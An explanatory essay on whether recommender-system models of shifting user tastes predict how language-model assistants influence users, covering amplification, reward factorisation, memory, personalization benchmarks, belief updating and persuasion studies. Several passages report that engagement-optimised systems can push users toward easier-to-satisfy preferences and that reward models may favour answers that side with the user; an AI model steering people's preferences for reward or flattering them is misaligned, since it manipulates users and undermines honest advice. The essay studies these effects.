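# What recommender models of changing user preferences can predict about language-model assistants

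## How recommender models describe changing tastes, and how an assistant differs

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a large collection, such as videos on YouTube, songs on a streaming service or films on Netflix. Most recommender models treat a person's tastes as fixed and estimate them. Since about 2019, a smaller body of research has modelled how the items shown change those tastes. These models predict that mild preferences become strong, that people drift toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, and that users can no longer reach some items.

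A language-model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, writes its answers instead of choosing from existing items as a recommender does. It can also give reasons, respond to objections and may keep notes on the user. People ask assistants about their work, health and politics, so an assistant could plausibly change what they want, as a feed could. How well the recommender models predict that influence depends on their assumptions.

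### Tastes as a short list of numbers

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe the standard method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. They had used it in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Each film gets a short list of numbers that measure how much it has of certain qualities. Each user gets a list of the same length, called the preference vector, that measures how much they care for those qualities. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, called the inner product, is the user's affinity for the film, which the system uses as its predicted rating.

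Suppose there are only two qualities, seriousness and action, and a viewer, Ana, has the preference vector (0.8, 0.6). She likes serious films and, a little less, action films. Her affinity for a war drama at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

| Film | Seriousness | Action | Ana's affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War drama | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Courtroom drama | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Mild thriller | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
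| Car-chase comedy | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Gentle romance | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.96 |

The system still needs a policy, a rule for choosing what to show based on its record of the user. The simplest policy shows the unseen film with the highest affinity, so Ana gets the war drama. Other policies choose at random, with better odds for films with higher affinity, so they sometimes show her the car chase.

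Real systems use more numbers, typically 20 to 100 according to Koren and colleagues, and nobody has to write the labels. Software fits the vectors by finding the numbers that best reproduce past ratings. On the Netflix data, the first number separated lowbrow comedies and horror from serious films with strong female leads. The full prediction also includes averages. If the mean rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the mean, and a critical viewer rates films 0.3 stars below it, the starting guess is 3.9 stars, which is then adjusted for affinity.

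### Letting the numbers move

Koren and colleagues already let a user's preference vector change over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Their model takes the change as given and tracks it, while the newer models make it depend on what the system showed. The newer models therefore need an update rule, a formula that calculates tomorrow's vector from today's vector and the content just seen.

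Suppose each film Ana watches moves her vector a tenth of the way toward the film's own. After the war drama, her vector is (0.78, 0.62). Her affinity for that kind of film has risen from 0.960 to 0.964, and her affinity for the courtroom drama has fallen from 0.80 to 0.78. The changes are small, but the policy uses the new affinities to choose her next film, which moves her vector again. This cycle, in which the system's output changes the user and the changed user then changes the output, is called a feedback loop. Most of the theory is about where the loop ends up after many rounds.

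*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) lists the worries that prompted this work as radicalisation, polarisation, boredom and rabbit holes, which are runs of recommendations that lead a person deeper into a narrow subject. Boredom lowers a person's liking for what they have just had too much of, while a rabbit hole raises it, so a modeller has to decide whether exposure increases or decreases liking. The paper uses a rule called biased assimilation, taken from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła and colleagues, 2019), in which people move toward content they already like and away from content they dislike.

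There was also an engineering motive for modelling changing tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) points out that the usual algorithms treat tastes as fixed even though their recommendations change them, so any influence is an unintended side effect. That influence may be benign, as when a listener finds a new favourite album, but it also makes recommenders harder to evaluate. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) suggests that assuming fixed tastes may help explain why tests on stored data predict a recommender's live performance so poorly.

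### Three predictions

Amplification is the growth of a mild initial leaning into a strong one through a feedback loop. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a user who becomes slightly more likely to enjoy what already suits them and slightly less likely to enjoy what does not. The system narrows its selection in response to the user's reactions, and the user's preferences shift a little further. In this model, likes and dislikes keep getting stronger and never settle. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that amplification can happen even with content that is rare on the platform, provided the user starts with some affinity for it.

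Easy-to-satisfy drift is the movement of users toward preferences that earn the system high reward with little effort. A platform may hold a thousand videos for one taste and a dozen for another, and a person with a passion clicks more than a person with a mild interest. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that long-horizon optimisation, which trains a system on the sum of future rewards, therefore gives it an incentive to move people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. A myopic system, trained only on the immediate response, lacks that incentive but can still push people the same way by accident. In their simulation, the long-horizon system moved a whole cohort's preferences to the same point, and the myopic system did so to a lesser degree. The simulated users' own choices contributed somewhat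 to this drift, though. As Curmei and colleagues describe them, these users choose their next tastes partly for convenience, favouring those they expect to be more engaging.

Reachability is whether a user can, by their own actions, get the system to deliver a given item. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) count an item as reachable if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it, and they show that some items can be unreachable for everyone. The mild thriller in Ana's catalogue is one such item, because no preference vector ranks it first while the other four films are unseen. Even a viewer whose preference vector is exactly (0.3, 0.2) has an affinity of only 0.13 for it, against 0.30 for the courtroom drama and 0.34 for the war drama.

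It is unclear how well these models describe real recommenders. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West describe conflicting evidence in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Automated audits that blindly follow recommendations end up in increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, yet browsing records suggest that real people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. Curmei and colleagues cite audits that point the same way, and they object that some of the models imply unlimited interest in one kind of content, which is implausible for people. A weak effect in assistants would therefore not distinguish them from recommenders, where the effect may also be weak.

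### How an assistant is made and used

The company that develops an assistant starts with pretraining. It takes a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights. It then adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token, or word fragment, in a large body of text. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, that text contained more than ten trillion tokens.

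The same summary lists preference data among the text, but that data is used at a later stage. People compare candidate answers and mark the better one. The company trains a reward model on these judgements to predict which response people would rate higher, then adjusts the assistant toward answers that score well. Companies also use automatic checks, such as whether code runs. The people giving the ratings may not be the people who later use the product.

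After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the assistant, so nothing a user types changes them, although a company may later train a new version on feedback it has collected. Everyone who uses a given version uses the same weights, and sometimes two products share them. Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights and that Fable has additional safeguards. The input differs between conversations. The model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which holds the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Once a conversation ends, its text has no further effect unless the product stores some of it.

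Many products now do store some of it. Assistant memory consists of saved notes or summaries from past conversations that the software adds to the input of later ones. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of facts, saved mostly when a user asked. A background process now goes through past chats and composes an up-to-date picture of the person, with a summary that the user can read and correct. In the announcement's example, someone asks what to buy for automatic flash metering in underwater photography. With memory, ChatGPT names the person's camera, housing and flash units and recommends one compatible part, instead of giving a generic shopping list. In its help pages, OpenAI lists further sources for memory, such as connected email accounts, and cautions that memory does not retain every detail.

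### Five assumptions and a test

The recommender models differ in their formulas but mostly rest on the same five assumptions:

1. The user state is small. A short vector holds everything about the person that the prediction needs.
2. Exposure drives the update. Showing someone an item moves their tastes, by an amount that depends on the item and on the tastes they already have. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their own models make no distinction between seeing an item and consuming it.
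3. The catalogue is fixed. Dean and Morgenstern, for instance, take the set of items and their vectors as known and unchanging.
4. The feedback loop is closed. The user's reaction changes what the system shows next, round after round.
5. The objective rewards engagement, whether the system counts clicks, watch time or ratings.

A prediction carries over to assistants only if its assumptions hold for them, or if someone can rederive it without the ones that fail. Each prediction has to be checked separately because each relies on different assumptions from the list. The prediction about the unreachable thriller depends on the short vector and the fixed catalogue, but does not require Ana's tastes to change. The prediction that tastes drift toward ones that are easier to satisfy requires tastes that can change and an objective that rewards changing them.

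The cause of amplification is harder to identify. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they do not. In that model, even randomly chosen items eventually push interests to extremes, though slowly, so amplification requires no engagement objective and hardly any policy. It does require repetition. A system with a finite catalogue must keep repeating some item indefinitely, but if new items arrive fast enough, the system can cap how often it shows each one and keep interests from reaching extremes. In this model, amplification therefore depends mainly on the update rule and the fixed catalogue, while the recommender determines how fast it happens.

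A recommender model's prediction could also be true of assistants even if its assumptions are false for them. Assistants might strengthen people's leanings in a way that no recommender model includes, and the evidence for that would have to come from studying assistants.

### A music feed and a career question

Suppose Ana, a lawyer, plays a music feed on the way to work and that evening asks an assistant whether she should retrain as a teacher.

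A few dozen numbers for qualities such as tempo and mood describe Ana's taste reasonably well for the feed, where a bad guess only makes her skip a song. Her question is harder to reduce to numbers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. These layers can conflict. Ana may long for a quieter month, need to pay a mortgage, think of herself as a lawyer and believe that teaching matters more. A single affinity score for "teaching" would have to combine all of that. The assistant stores no such score and has only text about her.

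Hearing a song plausibly often changes how much Ana likes it, although people can limit how much they take in from a feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) replaces the passive user of earlier models with one who can cut down on recommended content, and finds conditions under which the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting that user's opinion. Exposure poorly describes what happens with the career question. The assistant might argue that a trainee's salary would not cover the mortgage, and whether this persuades Ana depends on whether it is true and whether she has savings, which she can mention in her next message. The assistant's questions may influence her too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form many preferences on the spot, influenced by how someone asks the question, and that making a choice changes a person's preferences most when those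 preferences were weak or uncertain. This may apply to Ana, who asked because she has not made up her mind.

The songs in Ana's feed existed before she pressed play, but the assistant composes its answers for her, so there is no list to search for items she can't reach. Its answers can still be repetitive even when the text is new. Ten new answers that all recommend teaching would count as ten unrelated items in the model by Jiang and colleagues, where repetition drives amplification, but to Ana they are much the same advice. Kalimeris and colleagues criticise the model for treating items as unrelated, since a reaction to one item reveals something about similar ones.

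When she skips a song, the recommender updates its estimate of her tastes and plays a different one within seconds, and this happens thousands of times a year. Her conversation with the assistant also creates a feedback loop, but it works through the context window and saved memory, while the model's weights stay the same. If she sounds excited about teaching, that affects the next reply, and a memory note that she is considering a career change may influence an answer she gets in March. She may also ask an assistant this question only a handful of times in her life, which leaves few rounds for any effect to build up.

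A streaming service has good reason to reward listening. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports, from a commercial music recommender, a high correlation between the rate at which users leave and how well the service matches their preferences. The assistant's training rewarded answers that raters preferred, mostly one answer at a time, and the raters could not find out whether someone like Ana was content in a classroom two years later. The company that makes the assistant may well want her to keep subscribing, but that goal is not part of the training signal unless the company adds it. Raters can still favour an answer that sides with the person asking, and a reward model trained on their judgements would then reward agreement, even though the training did not measure clicks.

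## Can a short list of numbers represent a person in conversation?

A recommender can describe a viewer with a few dozen numbers because many people have rated the same films. Their ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. With ten thousand users and a thousand films, the table has ten million cells, nearly all of them empty. If ten qualities explain most of the ratings, ten numbers per user and ten per film, 110,000 in all, are enough to estimate the missing ratings. Ana doesn't have to rate the courtroom drama herself, because other people's ratings determine the film's numbers and her ratings of other films determine hers.

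That table has no usable columns in conversation. When Ana asks about retraining as a teacher, she gets an answer that nobody else will read. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that having a column for every possible text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048, the number of possible texts has more than nine thousand digits.

They get around this by describing answers by their content. A frozen neural network converts each question and answer into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Similar answers get similar numbers, so a rating of one provides evidence about the others. The software then learns a few reward functions that all users share, and a weight for each user on each function. One function might score how concise an answer is and another how formal. A user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of these scores, which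 is the same inner product as in the film example.

Suppose a user puts weight 0.7 on concision and 0.3 on formality. Answer A scores 2 and 0 on the two qualities, and answer B scores 0 and 1. Their rewards are the weighted sums, 1.4 and 0.3. The logistic function turns the difference of 1.1 into a 75% chance that this user prefers A. Researchers call this a factorised reward model.

### How much a few personal weights explain

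Bose and colleagues tested their model on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. With fewer than four training examples per person, the model correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model shared by everyone.

The gain appears to come from a bug. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed the formatting, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than an off-the-shelf reward model that ignores who is asking. They report, based on correspondence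 with Bose's team, that the bug affected the published figures.

They then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On 200 people from Community Alignment, a second dataset with a median of 225 comparisons per person, the off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of choices and theirs predicted 67%. Setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For people new to the model, learning personal weights from five examples lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

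Agreement among users cannot explain this result. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment data, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary widely along two broad dimensions of values. Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether the method can detect differences, using synthetic users whose tastes they had set themselves. A user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, against 52% for shared weights. All the synthetic users judged the same answers. If each had judged answers written specially for them, a single shared rule, "prefer the answer written for this reader", would have predicted everyone's choices, and the test would have shown nothing about individual taste.

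So the method finds strong individual tastes when they exist in a form it can represent. Real tastes may be weaker or take another form. The embeddings also came from one network trained to score answers on a common scale, and that training may have discarded information about some of what people disagree on.

Other results are mixed too. In the human tests of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), some participants almost always preferred the personalised reply, while others were close to indifferent. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge personalised replies, and the models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM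 Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing one best guess of a user's weights with no measure of its reliability, so that a guess based on five ratings is treated as being as reliable as one based on five hundred.

### Two assistants with a user vector

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARS, which represents each user with two vectors of 256 numbers and leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. The long-term vector persists between sessions, while the short-term vector fades during a session and resets to zero for the next. A small model reads the chat and writes notes, each with a condition and an action, such as showing every step when solving algebra. VARS converts each note into a vector of the same length as the user vectors.

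When the user sends a message, a search collects candidate notes and a second model scores their relevance. VARS adds to each score the inner product of the note's vector and a weighted sum of the user's two vectors, then puts the top notes into the assistant's input. It computes a crude reward from the user's next message, which words like "thanks" raise and words like "redo" lower. A higher reward than usual moves both user vectors toward the notes just used, and a lower one moves them away. This update revises the system's estimate of the user, whereas the similar-looking update rules in the recommender papers describe the user changing.

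Hao and colleagues tested VARS on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each played by a language model. The users had 43 style preferences on average, and each took part in 60 sessions.

| System | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | User tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
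| Whole history in the input | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Searched notes, no user vector | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All notes in the input | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

Compared with written summaries, VARS produced small but statistically significant savings in turns and typing, but its gain in solved tasks could be due to chance. The vector did help choose among notes, since the same system without it ran out of turns far more often. But it represents the user poorly, as pairs of users with similar preferences barely had more similar vectors (a correlation of 0.04). VARS stores its information about a person in the text notes.

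*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a user with numbers added to the model's internal computation, instead of with notes. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. UPSHIFT records the activations for the model's initial reply and for its reply after the user asks for changes, such as a shorter answer. It subtracts the first list from the second and averages the differences over the user's sessions. For a new question, it adds a scaled copy of that average to the activations, which pushes the reply toward what the user usually asks for.

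The test used 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each and ten new topics for evaluation. A language model playing the user compared replies without knowing which system wrote them. Wang and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The best setting raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Each gain corresponds to winning about four in five direct comparisons.

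Much of that gain seems to come from changes that most of the simulated users would have liked, which fits what Eldagla and colleagues found in real ratings. Subtracting the user's direction instead of adding it lowered scores by roughly 240 and 282 points, but using someone else's direction, which the team tried for five users, lowered them by only 32 to 105 points, depending on model and setting. The LinkedIn profiles also didn't state what kinds of answers the person liked, so the judge had to guess.

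### What the numbers leave out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector has limited capacity to represent conditional preferences and cannot resolve conflicts between preferences. Someone may want brief answers at work and detailed ones about health. A vector that averages the two leads to medium-length answers, which are too long for work and too short for health questions.

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) found real annotators whose style preferences varied with the question. One preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe and flowing prose for tips on last-minute cramming. The paper shows mathematically that pooling such preferences can leave an error that more data does not remove. Its system stores style attributes with each past question and, when a new question comes in, reuses the attributes from the most similar one. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether assistants can infer such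 preferences from earlier sessions, and ties each preference to a particular person, place, tool or activity.

A longer vector could in principle represent preferences that depend on the situation, with one number for "brief at work" and another for "brief on health". Factorised reward models allow this, since their embeddings cover both the question and the answer. But twenty styles in fifty situations would require a thousand numbers, and few people will ever rate that many answers.

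Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary by situation. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and used software to score every post on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Differences between people accounted for only 26–28% of the variation, and the other 72–74% was between posts by the same person. The second figure is probably too high because it includes measurement noise, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes. Harry and colleagues reply that the figure is nearly the same for all 26 dimensions and for both of their scoring methods. Yet the two methods' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average, which suggests a lot of noise. The methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a post's profile, at 0.71.

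The list of numbers also leaves out a person's circumstances, which can reverse the right answer. Suppose Ana and another lawyer, Ben, have identical tastes in work, scored 0.8 for a secure income and 0.6 for work that matters to them. Both ask whether to retrain as a teacher. Ana has a mortgage, no savings and a safe job. Ben's firm is closing his office, and he has two years of savings and a guaranteed teaching post at the end of the course.

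| Person and option | Secure income | Work that matters | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana stays in law | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Ana retrains | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Ben stays in law | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| Ben retrains | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.02 |

Ana should stay and Ben should go, but a recommender would get one of them wrong because it gives "retrain as a teacher" a single vector for all users, as it does the war drama. The same choice would affect Ana and Ben differently, and an assistant can learn how only from what they tell it. *PairPref* (2026) tests this skill by keeping a preference and a request fixed while changing the situation, so that the assistant should use the preference in one answer and set it aside in the other.

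Reasons and beliefs matter too. If Ana is reluctant because she wrongly thinks trainee teachers earn nothing, she needs a correction before advice, but a vector records only her reluctance. A vector of tastes also leaves out how much she trusts the assistant, which matters because a user who has worked out that an assistant agrees with everyone will discount its agreement.

### Predicting a person and keeping up with one

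Even if a short list of numbers describes a person completely, an assistant's software can fail to keep its picture of that person up to date.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who each have a finite list of preferences with known values. A graph connects the preferences to one another and to events in the user's life, so a change in diet, for instance, can affect restaurant choices and then social plans. The software samples life events, changes the connected preferences and writes six months of conversation to match, about 4,300 turns per user. In one case, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. She mentions the job but never says that her taste has changed. The model being tested must then choose which of five replies suits her current preference, and one of the others matches her old preference.

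Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 frontier models, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models, some of them also among the 25, got wrong without the history. All 25 sometimes chose the outdated reply, which on average made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, against 25% if errors had fallen evenly on the four wrong options. The bias toward the old preference is therefore consistent but modest, and most of the errors have some other cause. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

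A smaller test on 200 questions suggests that the models had trouble inferring a new preference from a life event. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28.5% and 63.5% with the full history, and no better with only the relevant conversations. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points over the relevant conversations alone. Searching the history for relevant messages did not help the models tested with it, since a message about a new job has little in common with a question about discussion style. Some questions may also lack a clear answer. Given the old preference and the life event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 87% of the 60 questions checked.

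When the evidence about a user's preferences has changed, a good assistant might ask before acting. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the example of someone who says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries and then admits enjoying something sweet. They asked people which kind of reply they would want at each stage, then had eight models write replies in the conversations of 250 simulated users.

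| State of the preference | People who wanted a reply that simply acts on it | Model replies that mainly did so |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and never contradicted | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 59% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% |

The models were better at recognising acceptable replies than at writing them. Choosing among four written replies, they picked an acceptable one in 82% of uncertain cases and 84% of revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. When they wrote their own, they produced an acceptable kind of reply in only 37% and 48% of those cases. They followed the researchers' instructions about which approach to take 95% of the time. Acting on the stored preference therefore seems to be a default that training can change. In four open-weight models, training that rewarded matching the approach to the state of the evidence raised the share of acceptable replies from 48% to about 66%.

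These failures leave open whether a short list of numbers can represent a person. They matter for the feedback loop because an assistant that keeps catering to a preference the user has outgrown may help that preference persist.

### Predicting one attitude

A model of drift can correctly predict which way one attitude will move even if it describes the person badly. Suppose researchers ask people to rate a carbon tax from 1 to 7, have an assistant argue for it over several weeks, and ask again. A model that stores only each person's current rating and assumes that each argument raises it slightly may predict the average change well. It leaves out personal details such as mortgages, but across a large group these differences cancel out if they are unrelated to the direction of movement.

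Some of the evidence above supports this narrower use. The shared weights fitted by Eldagla and colleagues still gained about three points on people whose ratings were not used in the fitting, so a crude description shared across people has some predictive value for new people. Attitudes may also be stable enough for researchers to measure an influence on them. To set how often their simulated users change, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that a planned event might affect, before the event and about two weeks later. Only 17.5% of events shifted two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure excludes smaller shifts and events that shifted only one rating or all six.

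The approach fails when the direction of a user's shift depends on something the model leaves out. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 trust the assistant and move half a point toward its view, while the 30 who distrust it move half a point away. The average shift is +0.2, so a one-number model fitted to this group predicts the average direction correctly but is wrong about 30 people. In a group where only 40 of 100 trust the assistant, the average shift is −0.1, and the same model gets even the average direction wrong. In biased assimilation, the direction already depends on how much a user likes the content, but an assistant's users may also differ in whether they believe what it says, and representing that would take at least one more number.

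## How content changes a user: exposure rules and arguments

Recommender models use exposure rules to update preferences, so seeing an item is enough to change a person's tastes. An assistant can also give people reasons, which work by changing what they believe. The two accounts predict opposite effects when an assistant argues against a user's view, and researchers have tested this many times.

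### The biased-assimilation rule

Dean and Morgenstern write biased assimilation as a short calculation. Take the user's vector and add the item's vector, multiplied by the step size and by the user's affinity for the item. Then divide the result by its length, so that the new vector has length one, like the old one:

new vector = (old vector + step size × affinity × item vector) ÷ length of the sum

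Item vectors have length one too, so affinity runs from −1 to 1 and only the direction of a person's tastes matters.

Ana, at (0.8, 0.6), has an affinity of 0.96 for the war drama at (0.6, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, watching it adds 0.1 × 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.058, 0.077), to her vector. After rescaling she is at (0.785, 0.620), and her affinity for the war drama has risen to 0.967. If the service instead shows her the gentle romance at (−0.6, −0.8), her affinity for it is −0.96. The two minus signs cancel, so the romance also adds (0.058, 0.077). Under this rule an item and its opposite always have the same effect, so watching the romance she dislikes moves Ana toward war dramas exactly as far as watching the war drama she likes.

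The user's vector has a part that points along the item, which is the affinity, and a part at right angles to it. Each exposure multiplies the affinity by 1 + η, where η (eta) is the step size, and leaves the other part alone. Rescaling then divides both parts by the same positive number. Neither step can change the affinity's sign, so a user who starts out disliking an item will still dislike it however often they see it.

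The same split gives a formula for any number of exposures. Rescaling does not affect the ratio of the right-angle part to the part along the item, so each exposure simply divides that ratio by 1 + η. For a vector of length one, the square of the ratio equals 1/a² − 1, where a is the affinity. After t exposures to the same item, therefore:

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) × (1 + η)^(−2t)

In Dean and Morgenstern's paper, the exponent for a fixed step size is −t in Proposition 1 but −2t in its proof. Applying the rule one step at a time also gives −2t.

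Suppose a user starts with an affinity of 0.30 and the step size is 0.1. The ratio starts at about 3.18, and each exposure divides it by 1.1. After 10 exposures the ratio is 1.23 and the affinity is 0.63. The affinity reaches 0.90 after 20 exposures and 0.98 after 30. A user who starts at −0.30 goes to −0.63, −0.90 and −0.98 after the same numbers of exposures.

Dean and Morgenstern also consider a step size that shrinks with time, to represent people who become less sensitive to recommendations as they see more of them. If the step size starts at 1/10 and falls to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, the user who began at 0.30 reaches an affinity of only 0.53, 0.69 and 0.78 after 10, 20 and 30 exposures. The affinity still approaches 1, but more slowly. With either step size, a recommender can get nearly the highest possible ratings by finding any item the user likes a little and repeating it. Dean and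 Morgenstern consider this easy, so they turn to the harder problem of mixing content so that preferences stay nearly still.

### Rival exposure rules

Curmei and colleagues start from effects that psychologists have measured and write a rule for each. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their formula each item moves the user a fixed fraction of the way toward it, whether or not the user likes it. This is the rule that moved Ana a tenth of the way toward the war drama when her tastes first began to change. It agrees with biased assimilation about people who start out liking an item and disagrees about people who start out disliking it:

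| Exposures | Biased assimilation, from 0.30 | Biased assimilation, from −0.30 | Mere exposure, from 0.30 | Mere exposure, from −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Two further rules depend on expectations. Operant conditioning moves people toward content that turned out better than they expected and away from content that turned out worse. Hedonic adaptation pulls people back to a baseline whatever they see, as when they tire of a new song.

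The experiments behind these rules measured preferences about small matters. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products, and each additional showing raised their rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In a music experiment, listeners' happiness with a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Exposure alone therefore plausibly changes how much people like shapes and tunes. The results give little guidance about preferences on a carbon tax or a change of career, because people have reasons for those preferences.

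### When a reason changes the choice

A taste is how much a person values an outcome. A belief-based preference is a ranking of options that depends on what the person thinks each will lead to. Ana's liking for a secure income is a taste, while her reluctance to retrain may come from a belief about what trainee teachers earn. If so, learning what they earn can change whether she wants to retrain without changing her tastes.

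Suppose Ana values staying in law at 0.4. Retraining is worth 1.0 to her if the trainee salary covers her mortgage and −0.8 if it does not, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Retraining is then worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1 on average, so she prefers to stay.

She tells the assistant this, and it finds several current adverts for trainee posts near her, all with salaries above what she needs. Ana thinks she would see adverts like these 90% of the time if local salaries generally cover her mortgage and 10% of the time if they do not. The ratio of these figures, 9, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over the other. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio. Her even odds become 9 to 1, so her belief that local salaries generally cover her mortgage rises from 50% to 90%. Retraining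 is now worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.82, and she prefers it.

A single message has reversed Ana's choice without changing the values 0.4, 1.0 and −0.8. Her choice changes only when her belief crosses her break-even point of two thirds, so the size of the change in her belief is a poor guide to whether she will switch. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have raised her belief to only 60%, and she would have stayed in law.

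Under this account, if the assistant sends the same adverts again next week, Ana learns nothing new and her belief stays at 90%. Under exposure rules such as biased assimilation or mere exposure, the second showing moves her almost as much as the first. This account also allows the change to be undone. If Ana later finds that the adverts were three years out of date, she can drop the evidence and return to 50%, and she will want to stay in law again. Biased assimilation does not allow this reversal, because content that opposes her new preference only strengthens it.

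The exposure rule and the belief account conflict most sharply over counter-arguments. If support for a policy is represented as one direction and opposition as the reverse, a supporter who reads a case against the policy has a negative affinity for that case. The rule then pushes them further into support, by as much as a case in favour would, which implies that arguing against someone's view should always backfire. On the belief account, a good argument against a view should weaken it.

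### Does arguing against people backfire?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of language models against human persuaders. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched them with a language model or a human persuader, without telling them which, or with a model that chatted about something non-political. The conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and people then rated their agreement again. Compared with the non-political chat, the models raised agreement by 13.9 points in the first two studies. The most effective group of humans, elite debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them, raised it by 9.7 points.

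Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% came to support it after talking with a model, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans. Biased assimilation predicts that nobody would change sides, because the sign of the affinity never changes. Random changes in people's answers when asked a second time cannot easily explain the 16.5-point gap between the models and the humans.

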